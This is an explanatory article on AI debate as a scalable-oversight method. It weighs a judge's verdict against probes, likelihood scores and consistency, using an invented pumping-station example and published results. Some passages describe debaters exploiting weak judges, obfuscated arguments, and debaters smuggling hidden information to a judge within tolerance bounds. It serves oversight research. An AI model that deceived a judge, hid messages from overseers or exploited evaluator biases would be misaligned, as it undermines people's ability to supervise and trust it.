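# When a debate judge's verdict and a model's internal signals disagree about which argument is correct

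## The debate, the judge and the other signals

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer or check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks the answer that seems correct. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

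A language model computes much that never appears in the debate transcript, and researchers can use some of it as evidence alongside the judge's choice. They can train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, look at the probabilities the model assigns to words, or ask it the same question many times and count how often its answer changes. Sometimes these signals support one argument and the judge picks the other. The right response for an overseer then depends on what each signal measures and which model it comes from.

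### How a debate runs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Each agent sees a question and states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which one wins. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Most judges could check a claim about passports, even though none could compare every destination. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), they acknowledged that people might be poor judges, either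 because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them or because they believe what they want to believe.

Experiments usually assign the answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took reading-comprehension questions with one correct and one incorrect answer and gave each debater one of the two at random. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, marked so that the judge could rely on it. On each turn the judge stated a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

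$$S = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p^*$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who continues twice and ends with 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42; with 80% on the wrong answer, about −2.42. Under this rule a judge does best on average by reporting an honest probability.

The judge in that experiment was weaker because it lacked the story. In other experiments, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is a less capable model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model write solutions to mathematics problems and also play a critic attacking them, with a smaller model as judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposed solution if it found no fault. No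 debater in their format has to defend an answer it would reject, so a hidden gap between the assigned answer and the debater's own view arises mainly in formats that assign answers.

An overseer can use the verdict as a training label or as a decision. Kenton and colleagues used it as a label. They sampled the judge eight times and rewarded the solver with the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic with $1-r$. If six of eight votes went to the solver, the rewards were 0.75 and 0.25. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described using the verdict as a decision, where agents debate a question about the world and the overseer takes the winner's answer as the right one. A single wrong decision affects only its own case, but when verdicts are training labels, a judge that errs in a predictable direction trains the debaters to exploit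 the error. Elasky and colleagues add that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

### The four signals

The *verdict* is the judge's choice between two answers, A and B, and $p$ is the judge's probability that A is correct. A human judge states $p$ directly. For a model judge, researchers can ask for a number, take the share of repeated votes that go to A, or read the probability that the model assigns to the word "A" when it must answer. All of these describe the choice the judge outputs, so they count as the verdict, even though the last one comes from the model's output probabilities. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are often easier to work with because they are zero at even odds and positive when the judge favors A.

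The record should also include the judge's opinion from before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges gave a true-or-false judgment and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that without the earlier judgment, nobody can tell whether a correct verdict came from the debate or from something the judge already knew.

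A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. At a chosen layer and word position, the model's state is a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers. A linear probe computes

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training consists of finding the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best predict known labels. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted such a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, reading $h$ at the last token of each statement. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The labels decide what the probe measures. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) the probe has the same form, but the activations come from just before the model answers "True" or "False", and the label is the answer that the instructions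 call for. A high output there means that the model is about to output "True", which under deceptive instructions is a different matter from the statement's being true.

The *likelihood score* needs no training. When a model writes or reads a text of $T$ tokens, it assigns each token a probability given everything before it. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, recorded these values for the arguments in a debate. Their average is

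$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens},\ \text{question},\ \text{context})$$

Dividing by $T$ stops long texts from scoring lower just because they are long. A mean of −0.3 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-0.3}$, about 0.74. The score also depends on the context, which for a debater includes the instruction to argue for A. A debater's likelihood score on its own speech therefore reflects how predictable the speech was given that instruction, and is poor evidence about whether A is right.

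*Consistency* is the share of answers that match the most common one when the same question is asked $n$ times, perhaps in different words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used this to establish four models' prior beliefs before they debated. They ran 300 contentious questions five times per model, took the most frequent answer, then paraphrased each question and discarded it if any model changed sides, which left 145 questions. For a judge, the obvious thing to vary is the order of the arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) presents each debate in two versions, with the answers and the arguments swapped, so a judge that picks whichever comes first will change its answer between them. A high consistency score rules out some noise, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will also score high.

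### A debate with a conflict in it

The following example and its numbers are invented. A pumping station shut down after two valves failed. Debater A must argue that the inlet valve failed first, and debater B that the relief valve did. Both can read the station's 40-page maintenance log, but the judge, a smaller model, sees only the parts they quote.

Debater A gives a tidy 200-word timeline based on the 14:10 entry, "inlet valve stuck". Debater B writes 80 words and quotes the 13:40 entry, "relief valve not seating". Debater A replies that the earlier entry records a routine adjustment and that the failure came later. The judge accepts this and picks A.

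| Signal | Read from | Reading | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The judge's answer | Probability 0.70 for A (log-odds +0.85) | A |
| Probe | The judge's activations | Probability 0.20 for A (log-odds −1.39) | B |
| Likelihood score | A third model, given the question and the quoted entries | −0.9 for "The inlet valve failed first", −0.6 for "The relief valve failed first" | B |
| Consistency | The judge, sampled 16 times | A in 7 of 8 runs, and in 5 of 8 with the order swapped | A, less firmly after the swap |

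The overseers trained the probe on earlier debates in which an engineer had established the correct answer. If each answer is five tokens long, the gap in log-likelihood totals 1.5, so the third model gives B's answer about 4.5 times the probability of A's.

### Whose internals

The same formula means different things when applied to a debater, the judge or a model that took no part in the debate.

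The debaters have read the log, so their activations may carry information that the judge never received. In a debate with one correct answer, one debater is assigned to argue for a false answer, and it may represent that answer as false throughout. In that case, a probe that favours B on debater A's activations would reflect what debater A had found in the log, and it would be strong evidence against a verdict for A.

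The best evidence that a model can argue one thing and represent another comes from role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer in the voice of historical figures, then applied truth probes to false claims those figures would have accepted. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training moved these claims' scores by only 0.05. However, heavier training moved the scores of false claims by up to 0.28, and none of the models was debating. I expect a debater that is only prompted to take a side to resemble the model with light role-play training, but a debater trained for a long time to win is harder to predict.

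*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that a judge's verdict can leave out something the judge had available. On comparisons built so that the more polished answer was the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judge models fell below chance, while probes on the same models did far better. The paper separates three claims: that a probe can decode the better answer from the activations, that the activations influence the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. Its experiments leave the third open. The 0.20 in the valve case therefore shows that something in the judge's processing of the transcript has correlated with B being right in past debates, but not that the judge "really" thought B was right.

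Sometimes the omission is visible without a probe. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), model judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then ruled on the claim with the list in front of them. They often wrote down the counterevidence in their own words and ruled against it anyway.

A judge's activations can't reveal evidence the judge never saw. If an entry on page 31 of the log settles the matter but neither debater quoted it, a probe on the judge won't find it, though a probe on a debater might.

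A model that took no part in the debate offers something closer to a second opinion. It had no side to argue, and if it has not seen the speeches, their polish cannot have swayed it. But it may know less than the debaters, and if it shares training data with the judge, it may share the judge's errors. Its disagreement with the verdict does not show that anyone concealed anything. The overseer has two conflicting judgments and needs to know how reliable each one is.

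### Signals with different targets

Some disagreements are only apparent, because the two signals measure different things. A signal might measure any of at least five things, which people who work with these methods easily confuse: whether the answer is true, whether a model believes it, whether people prefer it, how confident the model is, and whether the model intends to deceive.

A debater can be mistaken, so its beliefs don't establish which answer is correct. Carro and colleagues point out that a speaker who defends a false claim is lying only if they believe it is false. A debater assigned the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and then even a perfect reading of its beliefs would support the wrong side. A debater may also disbelieve a correct answer it was assigned. If debater A has misread the log, a probe could correctly show that it believes B's answer even though the inlet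 valve did fail first, and the verdict for A would still be right.

Most probes on judges predict which answer people prefer. Mukherjee and Sitaram, for example, use labels that record which answer human annotators favoured. They treat these labels as noisy, and when a question has a factual answer, the annotators can all favour the wrong one. The valve probe avoids this problem because an engineer supplied its labels, but having an engineer do this is expensive.

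The likelihood score is only a rough measure of a model's confidence. Keramati and colleagues list ways that the measures in a debate can disagree: a model can be confident in reasoning that a judge rates as weak, reach a correct answer with low confidence, or reach a wrong answer after highly rated reasoning. In the valve example, the phrase "relief valve failed" may also be more common in the third model's training data than "inlet valve failed". The score would then favour B even without the evidence in the log.

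Intent also matters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes that can all be described as lie detectors of some kind. One was trained on the truth value of plain factual statements, another on the same statements presented as the model's own words, and a third on role-play scenarios. There is no reason to expect these probes to agree on a debater assigned the false side, because that debater is following instructions and the judge knows that one side must be saying something false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related case, conversations in which the user expects a false statement and a true one breaks that expectation. Probes trained on ordinary truth transferred poorly to these conversations.

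The sharpest demonstration that a conflict can be an artefact of labelling is due to Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and reverse it for a rival. Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always identical, so nothing in the training data can settle which of them the probe has learned. With rivals the two are opposites. Jayabahu scored one such probe by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as guessing. As a detector of truth it scored 0.006 on rival conversations. As a detector of the prescribed answer the very same probe must therefore score 0.994. It looked as though the model had hidden the truth, yet a probe trained on both kinds of conversation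 recovered the bit perfectly. (That probe also had more data, and the bit was stated in the prompt, so the model had only to retain it.)

A debater in the assigned format is in the same position as the model facing a rival. If overseers train a probe on honest question-answering and run it on debater A, an output of "A" may indicate that A is true, or only that A is the assigned answer. The overseers could then mistakenly conclude that the debater's internal signals agree or conflict with the judge's verdict.

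In the valve case, the verdict and the judge's probe really do conflict, because both are about which answer is correct and both draw on the same judge reading the same transcript. The third model's likelihood score is weaker evidence until someone checks how that model scores the two sentences without the quoted entries.

### Four ways to respond

In the valve debate, an overseer can *follow the verdict* and record A, on the view that the debate was designed to bring out the truth and that the other readings have not been shown to be good enough to replace it. The overseer can instead *follow the internal signal* and record B, which in practice requires a rule, fixed in advance, for when a probe or a likelihood score overrides the judge's choice. A third option is to *combine* the signals into a single probability, with a weight on each, and accept the more probable answer. Finally, the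 overseer can treat the disagreement as a warning and *audit* the case by having an engineer read all 40 pages of the log, with no label or decision recorded until that is done.

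## The case for letting the verdict decide

A debate leaves a record of the claims that led to its verdict, so anyone who doubts the verdict can check them. In the valve debate, that person could look up the 13:40 entry and ask the engineer whether "relief valve not seating" describes a routine adjustment, as debater A claimed. If it doesn't, the verdict for A loses its main support for a reason everyone involved can see.

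The probe's reading of 0.20 for A contains much less for a critic to examine. The critic can question the probe in general, by asking which examples the overseers trained it on or how often it errs, but the reading contains no premise about valves to disprove. People who favour the verdict see this as a reason to leave decisions with the judge, especially when someone will have to justify them later.

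They also argue that in a zero-sum debate, B gains whatever A loses, so B has a reason to search A's speeches for mistakes. Nobody has a similar reason to search a probe for mistakes. Jayabahu's truth probe tracked the prescribed answer instead of the true one, and Jayabahu discovered this only by testing it on conversations with rivals.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which a critic helped the judge reach the right verdict. The task was to write a program that builds a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposed program treated a request as impossible only if $s < n$. But the root's subtree contains all $n$ nodes, and each of the other $n-1$ subtrees contains at least one, so the sum is never below $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample cases from the problem statement and accepted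 the program. A critic then gave the correct bound and a counterexample, $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge derived the bound for itself, traced the program on the counterexample and rejected it. It could do this without being able to solve the original problem.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The early evidence on debate was mixed. Experiments in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 when they hid the text from the judge, so that the debaters could supply evidence the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also hid the text in 2024, and its human judges reached 88% accuracy. That year, Zachary Kenton and others tested weaker model judges on tasks with no hidden text, and debate did not consistently beat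 asking the judge directly.

Elasky and colleagues returned to this harder setting, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. They used five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge labeled each solution correct or incorrect. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

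They scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct and incorrect solutions separately, F1 combines precision $P$ (how often the judge is right when it gives that label) with recall $R$ (how many of the solutions that deserve the label receive it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because its F1 on incorrect solutions is zero.

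| Debater / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
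| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it.

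In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critic's opening came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The verdict was about as reliable as the critic's opinion and would tend to repeat the critic's mistakes. These were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so an overseer who follows the verdict in this format should probably trust a rejection more than an approval. Most of the improvement also came from rejections, since judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 points less often but rejected correct ones about as often as before.

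One of the judge's failures supports relying on the verdict, because it left a written record of the mistake, which an error in a probe reading does not. A program gave the wrong output for $n=0$, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks in which the row for $n=0$ cited a special case that the code did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The verdict was wrong, but anyone who compares the objection and the false row with the code can find the mistake.

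Another result challenges the view that debate is valuable because each side can answer the other. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening, 94–99% of verdicts in the successful pairs stayed the same, so a single independent critique was enough to produce nearly all of them. Rebuttals might still matter when developers train models through debate, which these experiments did not test.

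Five pairs are too few to settle why debate helps. The three that improved were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the pattern. But overseers can easily test the two conditions in advance. They can label a small sample of cases to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either condition fails, there is little reason to prefer the verdict just because a debate produced it.

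### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people hold strong views about COVID-19, and a program can't check claims about it the way it can check answers to coding problems and puzzles. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of them held mainstream views and half were sceptical of vaccines and masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in debates, while in consultancy a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

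Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, who went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker because the researchers chose the debate judges from people who had already done the consultancy task, and favoured those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Having better and more practised judges may explain some of the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. It doesn't as easily explain why accuracy rose within the debate sessions, since the debate judges began at nearly the same accuracy as the consultancy group.

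Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after a debate, the judges' probabilities were only slightly more informative than a constant 50%, so an overseer shouldn't take a human judge's "90% sure" at face value.

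The researchers also tested 184 climate claims, using only model judges. A single consultant arguing for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy. Their accuracy was steadier with debate, although GPT-4o's still depended on which debater spoke first.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports more recent and more mixed results. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The model judges in the table below had no belief imposed on them.

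| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The human judges improved most, but their final accuracy was only 57.6% on questions with two possible answers, which is a weak basis for overriding other evidence. In a separate group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. That group started ten points higher than the debate group and had less room to improve, so the comparison probably overstates debate's advantage somewhat.

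The model results matter more for an overseer who has recorded the judge's earlier opinion. When there are only two answers, a fall in accuracy means that the judge switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. So when Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer during a debate, its first answer was more often the correct one. When GPT-5.2 changed its answer, the later one was more often correct. Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy is not significant at the usual 5% level and may be chance, but Gemma's is too large to be chance. Following the verdict is a poor rule when debate makes the judge less accurate, and an overseer can only find out whether it does by testing the judge on labelled cases.

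The results were probably uneven because the models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate and could still be misled by it. The valve case is more favourable, because the judge has not read the log and depends on the debaters for evidence. A judge that starts out firmly wrong is a different problem. When instructed to hold a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% accuracy before debate to 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instruction, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

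Human verdicts were more reliable when judges were confident and when several verdicts were combined. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of judgments after debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. When several people's verdicts were combined, with more weight for the more confident, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Letting judges discuss the case first had no measurable benefit. With model judges, discussion among copies of the same model was risky because judges in the minority often switched to the majority's verdict, whether or not it was right. An overseer who wants a more reliable verdict should therefore collect independent votes.

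None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites one recent attempt at such training, in which accuracy on mathematics rose but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation with debate training than with a standard alternative, but the accuracy figures above may still overstate how well a judge would do against debaters with long practice at persuading it.

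### Bringing the internal signal into the debate

An overseer may not have to choose between the verdict and an internal signal if the debaters can show the signal to the judge. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a format of this kind:

1. Two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, argue before a person who picks the winner, and developers train the model to win.
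2. Each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of the other. At its second turn, Bob can question a copy of Alice as it was at its first turn, and the judge sees the answers. That copy doesn't know what Alice went on to argue, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.
3. Each debater can also apply transparency tools, meaning methods for reading a model's internals, to those earlier versions. A debater can win by presenting evidence that its opponent is deceptive or dangerous.

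Hubinger's tools are meant to detect deception, but debaters could also use the format to present evidence about the answer. In the valve debate, B might run a truth probe on A and report that A's activations favour the relief valve. A could reply that the overseers trained the probe on honest question-answering, and that it reacts to any debater arguing an assigned side. The judge would then consider the reading together with A's objection, whereas a probe score used on its own would go unchallenged.

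To use the probe's reading, the judge needs to know how often the probe flags debaters who are right and debaters who are wrong, but not how the activations produce the reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe flags 80% of debaters who defend a wrong answer and 30% of those who defend a right one. If it flags debater A, the judge should divide the odds in A's favour by $0.8/0.3$, or about 2.7. A judge at 0.70 for A would drop to 0.47, provided the reading is independent of whatever had persuaded the judge. If the probe flags 80% of both groups, the judge shouldn't change its estimate. A judge told only that "the probe detected deception" can't tell which of these cases applies.

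The judge also needs to know what the debater left out. A debater with twenty probes can present only the reading that favours its side. Its opponent can object only if it can see the other nineteen, so it would be safer for the overseers to choose the tools in advance and give the judge the readings for both debaters. Even then, a weak judge may take the numbers on trust. In two of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge often failed to check an objection about a short program, and a probe reading is harder to check.

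Hubinger has two doubts of his own. The second debater must argue for an answer it believes is less likely to be correct, so any rule against deception would have to allow this while still forbidding dangerous deception. He suggests requiring models to care only about the current debate, but thinks this might be hard to enforce. His other doubt is about training. Debaters must learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that finding it wins debates. They would need deceptive models to practise on, but the method is meant to avoid producing any.

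Hubinger reports no experiment, and debaters couldn't read one another's activations in any of the recent studies of judge accuracy described above, so those studies can't show whether judges would use such evidence well. A simple first test would add probe readings and the probe's error rates to some transcripts of existing debates with known answers, then compare the accuracy of verdicts with and without them.

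### Flaws that nobody can locate

An opponent's incentive to expose errors does little good if it can't find them. In an *obfuscated argument*, a flaw exists but neither side can say where. Imagine that debater A replaces its timeline with a pressure calculation of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. B is confident from its own reading of the log that the conclusion is false, so it knows there must be an error. But it can't identify the wrong step, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Cross-examining A may not help, because A may not know where the error is either. B could simply insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but A could say the same about any long argument of B's.

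Elasky and colleagues reply that the worry does not directly apply to their format, because the theory behind the worry assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal, with particular gaps in computing power between the parties. Their tasks also offer a way around it, since a critic who finds an input that breaks a program has shown that the program is wrong, even if the critic can't identify the faulty line. Many questions that overseers care about, such as why a pumping station failed last month, can't be tested this way.

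A real flaw that the critic finds can also mislead the judge. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems from the last few months. A critic could expose one of these steps and persuade the judge to reject a correct answer.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a format designed to counter obfuscation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* lists it among the theoretical work on debate.

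Without a tested remedy, obfuscation is a serious problem for anyone who would always follow the verdict. B's activations may reflect its confidence that A's conclusion is false even when B has no specific objection. B could say it is confident, but it has an incentive to say so in every debate, so the judge would learn little. An internal signal might provide information here that argument can't, although the judge could also decline to pick a winner.

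### When a little checking hurts

A small experiment with fictional worlds suggests that letting the judge check some facts can backfire. The experimenter used a model to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them, then had two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debate each question three times. The judge did not have the description that the debaters had, but could put a limited number of questions to another model, which had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

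| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for the wrong answer, 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Wins for the wrong answer, 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

The larger judge was almost always right with no questions, even though its only information about these worlds came from the debaters. Two questions raised its error rate about fivefold. The zero in the last column is based on only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other columns.

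The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a roughly true claim by the honest debater and the fact-checker wrongly answered "no". For example, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and concluded that this debater was right overall.

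Defenders of the verdict can fairly blame the first cause on a badly designed fact-checker, and the larger judge made no errors when it could ask 20 questions. The second cause is harder to dismiss, because people also come to trust a speaker after confirming one of the speaker's facts. Both causes apply to debate with transparency tools too, because a probe reading is another partial check by an imperfect instrument. A judge who receives one reading about one debater is in much the same position as a judge who can ask only one question.

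### Correct verdicts with other effects

Even a judge that always picked the right answer would not remove every risk. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, start from the fact that a debater can usually win in many ways. It chooses which true claims to present, in what order and with what emphasis, and it can make those choices to serve another goal. Suppose debater B is right about the relief valve and wins by quoting log entries that also make a maintenance contractor look careless. The verdict would be correct and every quotation accurate, but the judge would also have formed an opinion of the contractor that nobody had debated.

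In their model, a debater has a task objective $\Phi$, such as winning, and a latent objective $\Psi$, which is anything else it wants from the exchange. It maximises

$$\Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the latent objective, and it considers only strategies whose expected task performance stays above a threshold $\gamma$. If many strategies clear the threshold, the debater can pick the one that best serves $\Psi$ at little or no cost to its chance of winning.

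Holland and colleagues then apply this to a formal version of debate with cross-examination. One debater works through a long computation and at each step reports the probability that the next bit is 1. The other can stop the debate and dispute a report. The judge then estimates the probability from repeated samples and rules against the report only if it is off by at least a fixed tolerance. Within that tolerance, the first debater is free to shift its reports slightly up to signal one thing or slightly down to signal another.

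They measure the leak as mutual information, the number of bits that the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden variable beyond what the question itself reveals. Each step leaks very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. As a partial remedy, they let the cross-examiner test for a persistent bias across a window of several steps. This limits the bias but gives the judge more work, and the transcript may still carry hidden information.

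The result is theoretical and concerns an idealised protocol, so it does not measure how often real debaters behave this way. It also gives no reason to prefer a probe's answer to the judge's about which valve failed first, since the debater in the model can pursue its other aim while the verdict stays correct. It does suggest that when a deception probe fires on debater B and the judge still picks B, both may be right, because B's answer can be true while B uses the debate for something else. Reversing the verdict would then record the wrong valve and leave B's other aim unexamined.

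## The case for trusting activations over the verdict

A judge can pick the wrong argument even when its activations contain enough information to pick the right one, because a preference for long or polished text can determine its one-word verdict. People who favour the internal signal therefore think a wrong verdict may be a failure of output that a probe might correct. In the valve debate, they would side with the judge's probe and record B, since the judge may have picked A for its longer and tidier timeline.

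Mukherjee and Sitaram provide the best evidence for trusting activations over the verdict. They compared probes with verdicts for 50 judge models on eight benchmarks, and their results also show where this view fails.

### A test designed to fool judges

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers with human labels, the answer that looks better is the worse one. Mukherjee and Sitaram showed each pair to every judge in both orders and averaged the two results, so that any bias toward the first answer would cancel out. The averaged verdicts matched the human labels on only 45.6% of pairs, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. The same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on the easy part, so they could compare answers well when the worse answer didn't look better.

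The researchers then fitted a probe to each judge without changing the judge itself:

1. Run the judge on both orders of a pair. At every layer, save the activations from the position where the judge is about to give its verdict.
2. Turn the activations into a short list of numbers. One version applies the model's own final output step to each layer, which shows the verdict the model would give if it stopped there. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. The other version keeps the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers.
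3. Average the numbers over the two orders.
4. Train a logistic regression on four fifths of the labelled pairs and test it on the rest, rotating until every pair has been in the test set.
5. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, to see what accuracy the procedure reaches when there is nothing to learn.

The logit-lens probe reached 75.8% and the activation probe 84.6%.

Length could explain much of this. A rule that always prefers the shorter answer is right on 79.9% of the same pairs, and a probe trained on the labels could learn that rule. The researchers therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. The activation probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels, and it beat its shuffled version for all 50 judges. On a subset of pairs with balanced lengths, the probe scored 68.4% and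 the averaged verdict 48.2%.

These lower figures are the ones to use when arguing that the activations contain information about quality. They could still partly reflect surface features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone, and Mukherjee and Sitaram limit their claim to the features they removed.

### Where the probe helps

The other seven benchmarks cover ordinary chatbot answers, harder comparisons and safety. The table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges. Its first column of numbers is the *surface-confound score*, the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the two answers.

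| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Logit-lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
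| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

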